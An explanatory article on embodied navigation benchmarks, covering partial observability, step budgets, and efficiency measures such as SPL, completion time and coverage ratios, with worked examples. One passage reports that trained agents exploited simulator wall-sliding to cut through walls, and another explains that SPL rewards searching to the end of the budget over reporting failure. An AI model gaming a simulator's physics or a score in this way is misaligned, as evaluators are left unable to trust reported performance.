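# How benchmarks measure wasteful and unsafe exploration by embodied navigation agents

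## What are these agents asked to do, and when is exploration wasteful or unsafe?

An embodied agent is a robot, or a simulated body, that perceives and acts from a position in a space. Research on embodied navigation studies how such an agent can reach a place, find an object or gather information, usually inside a building it has never entered. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of buildings, starting positions and goals, with rules for scoring what each agent does. Many current agents choose their moves or answers with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. An agent that starts without a map has to explore, which takes time and energy and brings a moving machine close to people, furniture and other things that could cause harm or be harmed.

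Suppose someone asks a robot in an upstairs bedroom to check whether the stove is off. The robot cannot see the stove and does not know where the kitchen is. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) starts from a similar task, checking whether a laptop is on a desk, and treats finding the object as the first step towards doing anything with it.

The robot works in a loop. It takes in an observation, typically a colour image from a forward-facing camera, often with depth readings and an estimate of its own position. It updates its memory, which may be a map that a separate program maintains or simply the earlier images and text still in the model's input. Then it chooses a move, which leads to the next observation. On the way to the stove, the robot might see the landing, the stairs, a hallway with three doors, a tiled floor through one of them, and then a row of knobs.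 The robot also has to decide when to stop. *Enter the Mind Palace* (2025), whose agent answers questions by exploring or by recalling earlier observations, makes this decision an explicit step. It gives the language model a summary of the information so far and prompts it to judge whether that is enough. If it isn't, a second prompt has the model name the object or place to look for next.

### Partial observability

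The errand is hard because of partial observability, meaning that the agent's sensors show only part of what its decision depends on. Walls hide the kitchen, and once the robot is inside, a pot may hide a burner, or the robot may not be able to read the setting of a knob it sees edge-on. The robot also may not know where it is. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) describes a set-up in which the agent has no access to its own coordinates.

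The usual formal description is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought into artificial intelligence from operations research. It has these parts:

- a set of states, here every combination of floor plan, robot position and stove setting that might be the true one;
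- a set of actions, such as moving forward, turning or stopping;
- a transition function T, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another;
- a set of observations and a function O, the probability of each observation given the action and the state it led to;
- a reward for each action in each state, with costs entering as negative rewards.

Some navigation research accounts for resource use separately. *Racing the Clock* (2026) studies object search under a limited budget, where every action uses a positive amount of a resource, which can represent steps, time, distance or energy.

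Since the agent cannot see the state, it acts on a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every state that might be the true one. After an action a and an observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the chance that the action led to s′, the factor O weights that chance by how likely the agent's observation is in s′, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a corridor of four cells, where only the third, the goal, looks different from the others. A move goes in the intended direction nine times in ten and in the opposite direction otherwise. The agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary cells, moves east, and does not see the goal. It now assigns a probability of 0.10 to the first cell and 0.45 each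 to the second and fourth. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth cell rises to about 0.74. The agent learns a good deal about its position from not seeing the goal, just as a robot learns something from looking into a room and seeing no stove.

Two features of this framework matter for judging exploration. First, the agent needs memory. An agent that reacts only to its current image performs the same action in every place that looks alike, and can circle indefinitely. Second, the framework does not distinguish actions that gather information from actions that advance the task, because every action generally does both. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives forward, crashes, and thereby learns that it is in a dead end. Whether crashing was a good way to learn this depends entirely on the penalty assigned to it.

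### The tasks, and what ends an episode

An episode is one trial with a fixed place, starting position, and goal or question. The main tasks differ in what the agent receives at the start.

In point-goal navigation, the agent receives the coordinates of its goal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a set of recommendations from a working group, gives the example of a location 100 metres from the start along one axis and 300 along the other. The agent knows where the goal is but not which doors and corridors lead to it. In object navigation, the agent receives only a type of object, such as "refrigerator", and must find any example of it in an unfamiliar place, so it has to draw on knowledge of what refrigerators look like and where people keep them.

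In instruction-following tasks, the agent is given a route in words. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Room-to-Room dataset for this task, with 21,567 instructions averaging 29 words. In one, the agent must go upstairs, past a piano, through an archway and on to moose antlers on a wall. Because the agent has a route, it has less to search for, but it has more description to match against what it sees.

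In embodied question answering (EQA), the agent is given a question about a place instead of a destination. *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) proposed the task, using the example of asking what colour the car is. The agent may start with no car in view, and it has no floor plan. Some questions require much more travel than others. An agent can find the colour of a living-room chair by visiting one room, but it may have to search the whole house to count the bedrooms. The stove request is an EQA task, and it closely resembles a question in *OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues) about whether a microwave door is propped open. *OpenEQA* includes only questions that an agent can answer by moving and looking, without opening doors or cabinets.

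In the first three tasks, the episode ends when the agent issues a stop action or runs out of steps. Anderson and colleagues (2018) reject the older practice of ending a trial with a success as soon as the agent comes near the goal, because an agent can reach the goal by chance without recognizing it. For object navigation, Batra and colleagues also require the agent to stop where its body can stand, within about a metre of the object's surface, and with the object in view (or, in a looser version, where turning the camera would bring it into view). An episode fails if the agent stops at the wrong object or runs out of steps, as *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) specifies for its own trials.

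*Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (2021) notes that in embodied question answering (EQA), an answer action replaces the stop action. This difference matters because an agent can answer from anywhere, including where it started.

### Simulators, scanned homes and step budgets

Most of these trials take place in simulators, because physical robots are slow and breakable and laboratories can hardly reproduce each other's rooms, whereas anyone can rerun a simulated episode exactly. To make the simulated rooms realistic, researchers scan real ones. The Matterport3D collection, which Room-to-Room uses, contains 10,800 panoramic views of 90 buildings, including houses, hotels, offices and churches. Anderson, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the living spaces are very tidy, often luxurious, and contain few people or animals. These rooms are convenient for studying route-finding,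 but they leave out much of what a household robot might encounter. Other benchmarks use generated buildings, where designers can add smoke or darkness.

Simulators also differ in how an agent moves. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) separates discrete environments from continuous ones. In a discrete environment, the building is a graph of viewpoints, and the agent moves instantly to whichever neighbouring viewpoint it chooses, so it cannot bump into anything. In a continuous environment, the agent moves by small steps or towards nearby waypoints, and obstacles and imprecise motors affect where it ends up.

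The step budget is the largest number of actions an agent may take in an episode. The simulator paper *Habitat* (2019) allowed 500 for point-goal navigation, and *OVSegDT* (2025) and *CovNav* (2026) allow the same number for object navigation. The latter two use forward steps of 0.25 metres and turns of 30 degrees, so an agent could travel 125 metres in 500 steps if it never turned, and a full look around takes twelve steps. Other designers adjust the budget to the environment. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) allows ten steps per room, though each step can take the agent all the way to a visible object or through a doorway.

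A step budget limits how long an agent can explore, and *Racing the Clock* argues that it also changes which action is best. An agent with few steps left should try whatever is likely to succeed immediately, while one with many can first look around for information that helps later. A robot with forty steps to find the stove might reasonably take the nearest promising door, but with four hundred it might first walk to the middle of the hallway and look through all three doors. Whether a first move is sensible can therefore depend on the benchmark's budget.

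Prior knowledge matters as much as the budget. A robot that has operated in a house for a month does not need to search for the kitchen. Anderson and colleagues (2018) therefore distinguish three cases: agents that have never seen the test building, agents that receive a recording of someone else's tour of it, and agents that are allowed to explore it before the trial begins. The searches discussed here mostly fall under the first case.

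### Exploring by frontiers

A common way to organise such a search is to use frontiers, which are reachable points on the boundary between explored and unexplored space. As the robot's depth camera scans a room, the mapping program marks patches of floor as free, blocked or unknown. Frontiers lie where free patches border unknown ones, such as at a doorway or the far end of a corridor. The agent picks a frontier, travels to it and adds what it sees to the map. It repeats this until it finds the target, uses up its budget or has no reachable frontiers left.

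Most of the skill lies in choosing which frontier to explore next. The simplest rule is to go to the nearest one. With more information, an agent can weigh distance against the chance of finding the target beyond each frontier. Ordinary knowledge of houses helps it estimate that chance. Das and colleagues describe reasoning that a car is probably in a garage, so the agent should look for a door leading outside. Similarly, an agent looking for a stove should prefer tiled floor to carpet. An agent can run out of frontiers without having inspected everything, because it can enter a room and look at almost nothing. La Malfa and colleagues therefore measure rooms entered separately from objects clearly seen.

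### Four ways that exploration goes wrong

Exploration can fail when the agent travels without learning anything, stops at the wrong time, touches or nearly touches something, or enters or overlooks a hazard. An agent can avoid any one of these failures and still have the others.

Travel without new information includes going back into a room already seen, or shuttling between two frontiers without reaching either. Such moves barely change the agent's belief, but they are sometimes necessary, as when a robot must recross a familiar hallway to reach the only unexplored wing. When two doors look equally promising, even the best strategy will sometimes open the wrong one. The field's main efficiency score, success weighted by path length (SPL), does not separate such unavoidable travel from avoidable waste, because it compares the agent's route with the shortest path, which takes the full map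 to compute.

An agent can stop too early or too late. A robot checking whether a stove is off stops too early if it reports that the stove is off after a glimpse from the doorway, with two of the knobs out of sight. It stops too late if it has read every knob but goes on to tour the dining room. The number of steps alone is not enough to distinguish these errors, so La Malfa and colleagues also consider the share of rooms visited. Few steps and few rooms suggest premature stopping, while many steps and few rooms suggest wasted motion.

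Physical contact is a separate concern from route efficiency, because a robot can take a nearly perfect route and scrape the furniture all the way along it. In trials with a real robot, *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) capped collisions at 40 per episode to protect the machine. In simulation, the effect of a collision depends on the software. Several early simulators let an agent that walked into a wall slide along it. Trained agents exploited this to take routes that cut through walls, so Batra and colleagues turned sliding off for their 2020 challenge. Near misses are harder to measure, because a plain count of collisions does not distinguish a robot that stayed half a metre from a toddler from one that passed a centimetre away.

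A hazard is something that can cause harm whether or not the robot bumps into it. *SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) lists fire, fluids, injury, damage to objects and pollution among household hazards. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) adds that the danger depends jointly on the state of the place and what the agent does there. For example, a lit burner is more dangerous when a robot sets a dishcloth beside it than when the robot only looks at it. A robot can drive into a hazard or fail to notice one it could have found. The second error rarely occurs when a benchmark gives the agent a view of all its surroundings. For this reason, *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) replaced the surround views in an existing safety benchmark with first-person ones, so that the agent had to explore.

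An agent that moves less does not necessarily risk less, as the task set by La Malfa and colleagues shows. An evacuation alarm is sounding, and the agent must check an unfamiliar building for anyone left inside, then name the safest room in which to gather people. Imagine a clinic of six rooms, which gives a budget of sixty steps. One agent looks into the room next door, sees no hazard, names it and stops after eight steps. It has wasted no travel and touched nothing, and its choice is the best among the rooms it entered. But it has left four rooms unchecked for people, and one of them may be safer than the room it named. Another agent takes fifty steps, goes through all six rooms and names a better one. La Malfa and colleagues account for this difference by judging the chosen room twice, once against the rooms the agent entered and once against every room in the building. In a real building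 with smoke, however, each further room would expose the robot to more of it.

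## How is wasted travel measured?

Most navigation benchmarks report efficiency as success weighted by path length (SPL), a score that dates from 2018. Anderson and colleagues had found navigation researchers using incompatible tasks and tests, and they wanted a single summary number for comparing agents. For N episodes they defined it as

SPL = (1/N) × Σᵢ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ ÷ max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeds in episode i and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent may stop slightly short of the goal and still succeed, so pᵢ can be less than ℓᵢ. The term max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ) keeps the ratio from rising above one in that case.

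Suppose the shortest route from the upstairs bedroom to the stove is 12 metres. A robot scores 1 if it takes that route and stops. If it travels 16 metres because it tries the dining room on the way, it scores 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75, and if it travels 48 metres it scores 0.25. If it never finds the stove, or finds it but does not issue the stop action, it scores 0 however far it went. SPL is the average of these scores over all episodes.

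### Different robots with the same score

Anderson and colleagues give three examples of how SPL combines success and path length. An agent that succeeds in half of its episodes, always by the shortest path, has an SPL of 0.5. So does an agent that succeeds every time but travels twice as far as necessary. An agent that succeeds half of the time and travels twice as far as necessary when it does has an SPL of 0.25. Over ten errands, the robot with perfect routes gets five scores of 1 and five of 0, while the slow one gets ten scores of 0.5. Someone who wants the stove checked would probably not consider these two robots equally good, because the slow one always completes the job and the other fails half of the time.

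For this reason researchers normally report the success rate next to SPL. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the mean ratio of shortest path to actual path in successful episodes, and this can reverse a ranking. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 180 tasks in Minecraft reconstructions of real places, such as the White House and a district of Cape Town, where the agent has to visit named stops in order. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 85.6 per cent of the tasks with an SPL of 0.54, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 73.9 per cent with an SPL of 0.50. Dividing the unrounded figures gives about 0.63 for Astra and 0.68 for Opus 5.5, so Opus 5.5 took somewhat more direct routes when it succeeded. But the two models succeeded at different sets of tasks, and Opus 5.5 may have failed at the ones that demand the most searching, so the higher ratio doesn't show that it is better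 at finding routes. A fair comparison would use only the tasks that both completed.

Because SPL averages ratios, the same detour lowers the score far more on a short route than on a long one. Four extra metres reduce the score to 0.33 if the goal was 2 metres away, but only to 0.83 if it was 20 metres away. A benchmark full of nearby goals therefore penalises small detours heavily and does little to test long searches. *Prune-Then-Plan*, a paper on how question-answering agents choose frontiers, reports SPL separately for near and distant answers, and its improvement over an earlier agent appears only beyond 10 metres. Anderson and colleagues had similarly recommended reporting the distribution of the individual ratios as well as their average.

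It is harder to say what counts as a good SPL. Anderson and colleagues called SPL a rather stringent measure and expected 0.5 to be a good level in reasonably complex buildings that the agent has never seen. They suggested checking this by measuring how well people do on each dataset. *IntentNav* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports human results for object navigation. Its agent, also called IntentNav, learned from recordings of people steering a simulated robot through scanned buildings. In a sample of 300 recordings, people found the object 92.7 per cent of the time, with an SPL of 0.425. In their successful searches, the ratio of shortest path to actual path averaged about 0.46. The people saw only a forward camera view, without depth or position readings, so a robot with better sensors could score higher. Still, their score suggests that 0.5 is a demanding target for object search,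 where some of the travel beyond the shortest path is unavoidable and should not count as waste.

### What follows from scoring every failure as zero

SPL gives every failed episode a score of zero, so travel in those episodes has no effect on it, although much of the worst wandering happens there. A robot that gives up after 5 metres scores the same as one that wanders for 125, and a robot that stops one step too far from the stove scores the same as one that never leaves the bedroom. If an agent shuttles between two frontiers until its budget runs out, SPL records the failure but not the wasted travel.

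Giving up never improves the score either. If the robot finds the stove after 120 metres, it scores 0.1, and if it quits at 60 metres, it scores 0. An agent that maximises SPL should therefore keep searching to the end of its budget, even when a person would rather it came back and reported that it had failed.

Averaging path length over all episodes includes the failed ones, but the average is easy to misread without the success rate. In *Mine Odyssey*, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the shortest mean travel of any model, 620 blocks (a block stands for about a metre) against 1,033 for Astra, but it completed only 26.7 per cent of its tasks. When Cao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest setting, mean travel fell from 4,454 blocks to 2,020, success rose from 35.0 to 50.6 per cent, and SPL tripled from 0.08 to 0.24, all of which indicate less waste.

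Another remedy is to give partial credit. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *NavVerse*, a benchmark in which a simulated four-legged robot searches buildings and streets, define a variant called SoftSPL. It replaces the success term S with

max(0, 1 − final distance to the goal ÷ initial distance to the goal)

SoftSPL gives a robot that starts 10 metres from the goal and ends 4 metres from it a progress term of 0.6, then multiplies that by the usual path ratio. This separates a near miss from a robot that never moved. But *NavVerse* measures distance in a straight line, so a robot that stops just across a wall from the goal gets nearly full credit. Anderson and colleagues had recommended measuring along the walkable route for this reason. SoftSPL also gives no credit for a sensible search that led away from the goal.

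### Turning, waiting and time

Path length measures only changes of position, so a robot can spin on the spot or stand still for a minute without adding to it. This now matters in practice for agents that deliberate at length. Cao and colleagues counted "local stays", in which a model makes at least ten decisions in a row without moving more than one block from a fixed point. Astra spent 2.7 per cent of its decisions in local stays, while Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 51.7 per cent, often inspecting the map, working through menus and processing screenshots. These stays partly explain Gemini's short mean path.

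Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, proposed a score that includes time. For one episode it is

SCT = S × T ÷ max(C, T)

where C is the time the agent took and T is the shortest time in which a robot with its speed and steering could have reached the goal. They argue that SPL favours robots that halt, turn on the spot and drive off again, because such robots can hug the shortest path around every corner. A robot that steers while it drives travels slightly further and often arrives sooner.

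Their simulated robots had a top speed of 0.25 metres a second and could turn at up to 10 degrees a second. Suppose the goal is a lamp 3 metres away across an empty floor, 45 degrees to the left of where the robot is facing. One robot turns on the spot for 4.5 seconds and then drives straight for 12, arriving after 16.5 seconds. A second robot sets off at once, steering left at 10 degrees a second until it faces the lamp, and then drives straight. Its route is about 3.16 metres long and takes about 12.6 seconds. The first robot has a perfect SPL of 1, and the second has 0.95. If 12.6 seconds is the fastest possible time, SCT reverses the order, with 0.77 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

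To estimate T in a furnished building, Yokoyama and colleagues wrote a program that samples random positions on the free floor, joins them by turns and arcs that the robot could drive, and keeps the quickest connections. The estimate improves with more samples, and if it is too slow, every agent's score rises slightly. They also tested their approach on a real robot in an apartment. The agent that could steer while driving was 35 per cent faster than the one that had to stop to turn, although both had the same top speeds.

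T also depends on which robot's limits are used to calculate it. In the lamp example, a robot that can only turn on the spot could not have done better than 16.5 seconds, so it scores 1 when T is based on its own limits. To compare two designs, the evaluator has to use the same T for both. Yokoyama and colleagues considered and rejected reporting the average time of successful episodes, because times grow with the size of the buildings and the average does not show how fast the robot could have been.

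SCT leaves out energy, which Anderson and colleagues listed as worth reporting separately. It may also leave out the time a model takes to choose an action. Cai and colleagues found that their real robot needed about 1.4 seconds for each decision, and to avoid waiting, they had it choose the next waypoint while still driving to the last one. In a simulator that pauses between actions, a slow model loses no time. *Mine Odyssey* keeps the game running while the model decides, which is closer to conditions in a real building.

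### Choosing the reference path and recording the actual one

SPL compares the length of the robot's path with a reference length, and benchmarks differ in how they obtain both. The reference length depends partly on where the reference path ends. A robot that goes straight to a sink 12 metres away when another is 4 metres away scores 0.33 if the reference path ends at the nearest sink, and 1 if it ends at the sink the robot reached.

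In embodied question answering the endpoint is less definite still. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Your SCOPE*, define efficiency as the shortest path to the relevant information divided by the path the agent travels before answering. Someone has to decide where that information becomes available. If a person could read the stove's knobs from the kitchen doorway, 9 metres from the start, a robot that goes all 12 metres to the stove scores 0.75, and if the knobs are legible only from close up it scores 1. On one benchmark, their agent SCOPE raised answer accuracy from 52.6 to 59.1 per cent over an earlier agent, 3D-Mem, while efficiency slipped from 42.0 to 41.0 per cent. A fall of one point is too small to show that the better answers cost more searching, especially when the reference is itself a matter of judgement. (Whether to multiply such a ratio by the quality of the answer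 is a separate question.)

The reference path also depends on which movements the benchmark allows. Cao and colleagues compute theirs with a standard shortest-path search over a grid of positions half a block apart. Their movement model includes walking, stairs, ladders and short falls, but not swimming, jumping across gaps or button-operated transport. An agent that found a way to jump across a gap could beat the reference, but because the measure is capped at one, it would not show by how much. Cao and colleagues describe both path lengths as approximate.

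The benchmarks record the agent's position about once a second and add up the straight-line distances between those points. If the agent steps two blocks out and two blocks back between readings, the record shows no travel, so coarse sampling shortens the recorded path and raises SPL. Very fine sampling can lengthen it. *NavVerse* adds up the movement of the robot's body in three dimensions, and a four-legged robot's body rises, falls and sways as it walks. If that added 5 per cent to the recorded length, a perfect route would score about 0.95. These effects matter little when comparing two agents on the same benchmark, but SPL values from different benchmarks are not on the same scale.

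### Measures that show where the waste arises

A low SPL shows that an agent travelled too far, but not why. Cai and colleagues tested a VLM before training it, by having it choose which frontier to explore next. It reached the object in 55.8 per cent of episodes, about as often as choosing frontiers at random (58.7 per cent), but its routes were much longer, with an SPL of 0.14 compared with 0.22. The model kept switching between nearby frontiers and oscillated in place, which could be seen only in its movements. Several measures aim to record that kind of behaviour directly.

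Most measures of wasted travel start from coverage, the share of the reachable floor that the agent has seen or entered. Anderson and colleagues suggested it as a score for pure exploration, where an agent's only goal is to cover as much of a building as it can within a fixed path length. Wu and colleagues turn it into a rate called coverage efficiency, which is the number of different one-metre squares the robot enters divided by the metres it travels. A robot going straight down a corridor scores about 1, while one pacing up and down the same stretch scores less with every lap. Only squares the robot enters count, so looking into a room from the doorway does not raise the score.

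Another measure is average coverage over the episode, which is the area under the curve of coverage against steps, divided by the number of steps. It is larger for an agent that sees most of the building early than for one that reaches the same final coverage later. Mean turning angle is the total number of degrees the agent turns, counting both left and right turns, divided by the number of steps. It is meant to detect spinning and turning back and forth, which path length leaves out.

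*Prune-Then-Plan* uses an oscillation rate, the share of steps at which the agent chooses among the same set of frontiers as before. The rate is meant to detect an agent that keeps switching between frontiers without reaching any of them, which leaves the set unchanged. It was 0.42 for 3D-Mem and lower for the corrected agent.

Cai and colleagues define four ratios, which they calculate after the episode from the agent's recorded movements:

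- the exploration coverage ratio is the share of reachable free floor that the agent has observed by the end;
- the local scanning ratio is the share of six-step windows in which it moves less than 0.3 metres and turns through more than 60 degrees;
- the probing motion ratio is the share of 15-step windows in which it gets more than 1 metre from where the window began and ends within 0.5 metres of that point;
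- the redundant revisit ratio is the share of steps that reveal no new area and also bring it within 0.3 metres of a position it has visited before.

### One short path, scored ten ways

Imagine a robot in a narrow hallway, facing east, with its target 2 metres behind it. Each step moves it 0.25 metres, and each turn rotates it 30 degrees. It takes five steps east to look into a storeroom, makes six turns to face west, and takes thirteen steps to the target. In total, it takes 24 actions and travels 4.5 metres. At the speeds in the lamp example, each step takes one second and each turn takes three.

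The reachable floor is 32 square metres, of which the robot sees 6 at the start. Each step east reveals 0.8 square metres more, and each turn reveals 1. The five steps back to the starting point reveal nothing, because the robot has already seen that area. Each of the last eight steps reveals 1 more, bringing the total to 24 square metres.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| SPL | 2 m ÷ 4.5 m | 0.44 |
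| Success weighted by completion time | 26 s ÷ 36 s | 0.72 |
| Coverage efficiency | 4 squares ÷ 4.5 m | 0.89 per metre |
| Exploration coverage ratio | 24 m² ÷ 32 m² | 0.75 |
| Area under the coverage curve | average of 15.3 m² seen ÷ 32 m² | 0.48 |
| Mean turning angle | 180° ÷ 24 steps | 7.5° per step |
| Local scanning ratio | 3 of 19 windows | 0.16 |
| Probing motion ratio | 1 of 10 windows | 0.10 |
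| Redundant revisit ratio | 5 of 24 steps | 0.21 |
| Oscillation rate | 5 of 24 steps | 0.21 |

The calculation counts one window starting at each possible step. It also assumes that the robot re-evaluates its frontiers at every step and that each newly seen patch of floor shifts at least one frontier.

The completion-time score is well above SPL because even the quickest robot would have had to turn round, which takes 18 of the 26 seconds. The revisit ratio and the oscillation rate both come from the same five steps, when the robot goes back over floor it has already covered. It had finished with the storeroom and was heading, without hesitating, for the only part of the hallway left to explore. An oscillation rate of 0.21 does not distinguish an agent that hesitates from one that has to cross familiar floor.

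Coverage efficiency depends on where the grid is placed. The robot covers a 3.25-metre stretch of hallway, which usually falls across four squares. If the grid shifts, the stretch can fall across five, which raises the score from 0.89 to 1.11 for the same path. The score also depends on direction, because a robot driving diagonally enters about 1.4 new squares per metre, compared with 1 when driving parallel to the grid lines. These effects tend to even out over hundreds of episodes, but they make the score of a single episode unreliable.

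### Why a higher or lower value is not always better

Cai and colleagues warn against maximizing or minimizing any of their four ratios, and their comparison shows why. They scored people, IntentNav and a simpler agent that picks each action from its last five images, all in Matterport3D buildings.

| | Coverage | Scanning | Probing | Revisits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
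| IntentNav | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Agent using recent images | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

People covered less of the buildings than IntentNav did, although they were much better at the task. Cai and colleagues explain that people stop once they find the object, whereas an agent that fails may keep exploring until its budget runs out. They also say that the human recordings contain only successes, but this seems inconsistent with the 92.7 per cent human success rate they report. Coverage at the end of an episode depends on both how well an agent explores and how long it explores. Comparing agents after the same number of steps would separate the two.

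Scanning is similarly ambiguous, since an agent may turn around to look over a room or because it can't decide where to go. People scanned less than IntentNav and more than the simpler agent. Revisits are the clearest of the four measures. People revisited places least, while the simpler agent did so in almost half of its steps. Among the IntentNav variants that Cai and colleagues tested, those with fewer revisits also had more success. But the variants share most of their design, and the closest ones differ by only a hundredth or two, so this is modest evidence that the revisit ratio would rank unrelated agents correctly.

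The probing ratio should separate a purposeful glance into a side room from aimless movement, but its definition makes that difficult. With turns of 30 degrees, turning round takes six of the fifteen steps in a window, which leaves just enough for five steps out and four back. A robot that looks into a storeroom 1.25 metres away therefore produces one probing window, as in the example. A robot that retreats from a ten-metre dead end also produces one, because the window around its turning point is identical. More probing could mean that an agent checks side rooms briefly or that it keeps driving into dead ends.

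A robot can get a high coverage efficiency by stopping early. If it takes a single quarter-metre step and stops, it has entered one square in 0.25 metres and scores 4, which no robot that searches a building could match. Stopping early may also have affected the results in *NavVerse*. On the task of finding a type of place, such as a restaurant, an agent called LongNav-R1 had the highest coverage efficiency, 0.65, but succeeded in only 6.5 per cent of episodes, mainly because it stopped at wrong places. UniNaVid scored slightly lower, at 0.62, but succeeded in 11.4 per cent.

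Wu and colleagues also found that every agent covered less ground per metre travelled after leaving a building than before. UniNaVid, for example, fell from 1.26 to 0.81 on the same task. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to agents rotating on the spot and moving back and forth. Moving back and forth would explain it, but rotating would explain little of it, because turning in place adds hardly anything to the distance in the formula.

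An agent can also do well on the area under the coverage curve even if it stands still for part of the run. If the robot in the hallway had seen its 24 square metres at an even pace by step 12 and then waited for twelve steps, the area would have been 0.62 instead of 0.48. Plotting coverage against metres instead of steps would remove both the waiting and the turning from the curve. A low mean turning angle can come from a robot that drives straight down the wrong corridor, and a high one from a robot that stops where several doors meet and looks through each.

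### Which agents each measure suits

Coverage efficiency requires only a record of the agent's positions, and SPL requires that record plus a map for finding the shortest path, so evaluators can apply both to almost any agent that moves. Mean turning angle also requires headings. In discrete environments, where the agent jumps between viewpoints, its headings and travel times correspond to little that a real robot would do.

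The coverage and revisit ratios require a record of what the agent has seen, which an evaluator can build from the episode's positions and depth images even if the agent keeps no record itself. Cai and colleagues were able to score the agent that works from its last five images this way, though it has no map. A robot moving in quarter-metre steps is always within 0.3 metres of its previous position, so the revisit ratio's distance condition excludes nothing unless the evaluator ignores the most recent positions. Cai and colleagues do not state such a rule, and without one the ratio is just the share of steps that reveal nothing new.

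The scanning ratio works only for agents that turn in large enough increments. The robots that Yokoyama and colleagues simulated turned at most 10 degrees per step, or 60 degrees in six steps. The ratio counts only turns of more than 60 degrees in that span, so theirs would be zero however much they looked around. SCOPE takes in views in different directions at each step, so it has little reason to turn just to look, and a low scanning ratio would not be a fault.

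Oscillation rate is the most restrictive measure because it requires an agent that keeps one list of frontiers for the whole building and reconsiders it regularly. 3D-Mem reconsiders its list at every step, whether or not it has reached the frontier it last chose. Fine-EQA instead builds a new set of options from its map and current view each time it chooses, and it has to reach its chosen frontier before choosing again. *Prune-Then-Plan* therefore gives no oscillation rate for Fine-EQA, although that agent's routes also wander a good deal.

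Wasted travel is also harder to measure when agents write their own programs, because a single decision can contain a long stretch of movement. In one *Mine Odyssey* task, Astra climbed three circuits of a staircase with one command. That climb would count as one step in a ratio based on decisions, but as dozens in a ratio based on individual movements.

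## How much of a detour is unavoidable when the map is unknown?

SPL compares an agent's route with one taken by someone who already knows where the goal is, but in object navigation the agent has to find it. *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) describes SPL as a measure of the effort spent searching, which is fair except that the route used for comparison involves no search. In *StopWatch*, a paper on why agents walk past the objects they are looking for, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this an unfair reference for a task that requires search and move SPL from their main results to an appendix. How unfair it is depends on how much of the extra travel even a perfect searcher would need.

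### Three rooms off a hallway

Suppose a robot has to find a suitcase that is equally likely to be in any of three bedrooms. Whichever room it is in, the suitcase is 4 metres from the robot's starting point in the hallway. The robot has to walk the full 4 metres to see whether the suitcase is there, and it can only get from one room to another by going back through the starting point. Each wrong room therefore adds 8 metres to the robot's path.

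A robot that makes no mistakes enters each room at most once and stops at the suitcase. It travels 4 metres if the suitcase is in the first room it tries, 12 if it is in the second and 20 if it is in the third. The average is 12 metres, and the worst case is five times the length of the shortest path. The robot's scores in the three cases are 1, 4 ÷ 12 and 4 ÷ 20, so its expected SPL is about 0.51. Nothing distinguishes the rooms beforehand, so no robot could get a higher expected SPL here.

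Now suppose that the chances are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, perhaps because people usually keep suitcases in the largest bedroom. A robot that knows this and searches the likeliest room first travels 7.2 metres on average, and its expected SPL is

0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 ÷ 12 + 0.1 × 4 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.79

If it searched in the opposite order, it would average 16.8 metres and an SPL of 0.31. The worst-case ratio is 5 either way, because the suitcase could be in the last room it searches.

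### Unavoidable search and avoidable waste

An agent's average travel has three parts: the shortest path, the unavoidable search that even the best strategy needs given what the agent can know, and avoidable waste. When the three rooms are equally likely, the flawless robot's 12 metres consist of 4 metres of shortest path and 8 of unavoidable search. A robot with no memory, which picks a room at random each time, even the one it has just left, makes two wrong visits on average and travels 20 metres. That is 16 metres more than the shortest path, and 8 of those are avoidable waste.

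| Robot | Shortest path | Unavoidable search | Avoidable waste | Expected SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances, each room at most once | 4 m | 8 m | 0 m | 0.51 |
| Equal chances, no memory | 4 m | 8 m | 8 m | 0.47 |
| Unequal chances, likeliest room first | 4 m | 3.2 m | 0 m | 0.79 |
| Unequal chances, random order | 4 m | 3.2 m | 4.8 m | 0.51 |

The robot without memory travels 8 metres more than necessary but loses only 0.04 of SPL, because most of its extra travel falls in long episodes that already score close to zero. A robot that searches in random order scores 0.51 whether or not the target is equally likely to be in each place. It could not have done better when the chances are equal, but it wastes 4.8 metres per search when they are unequal.

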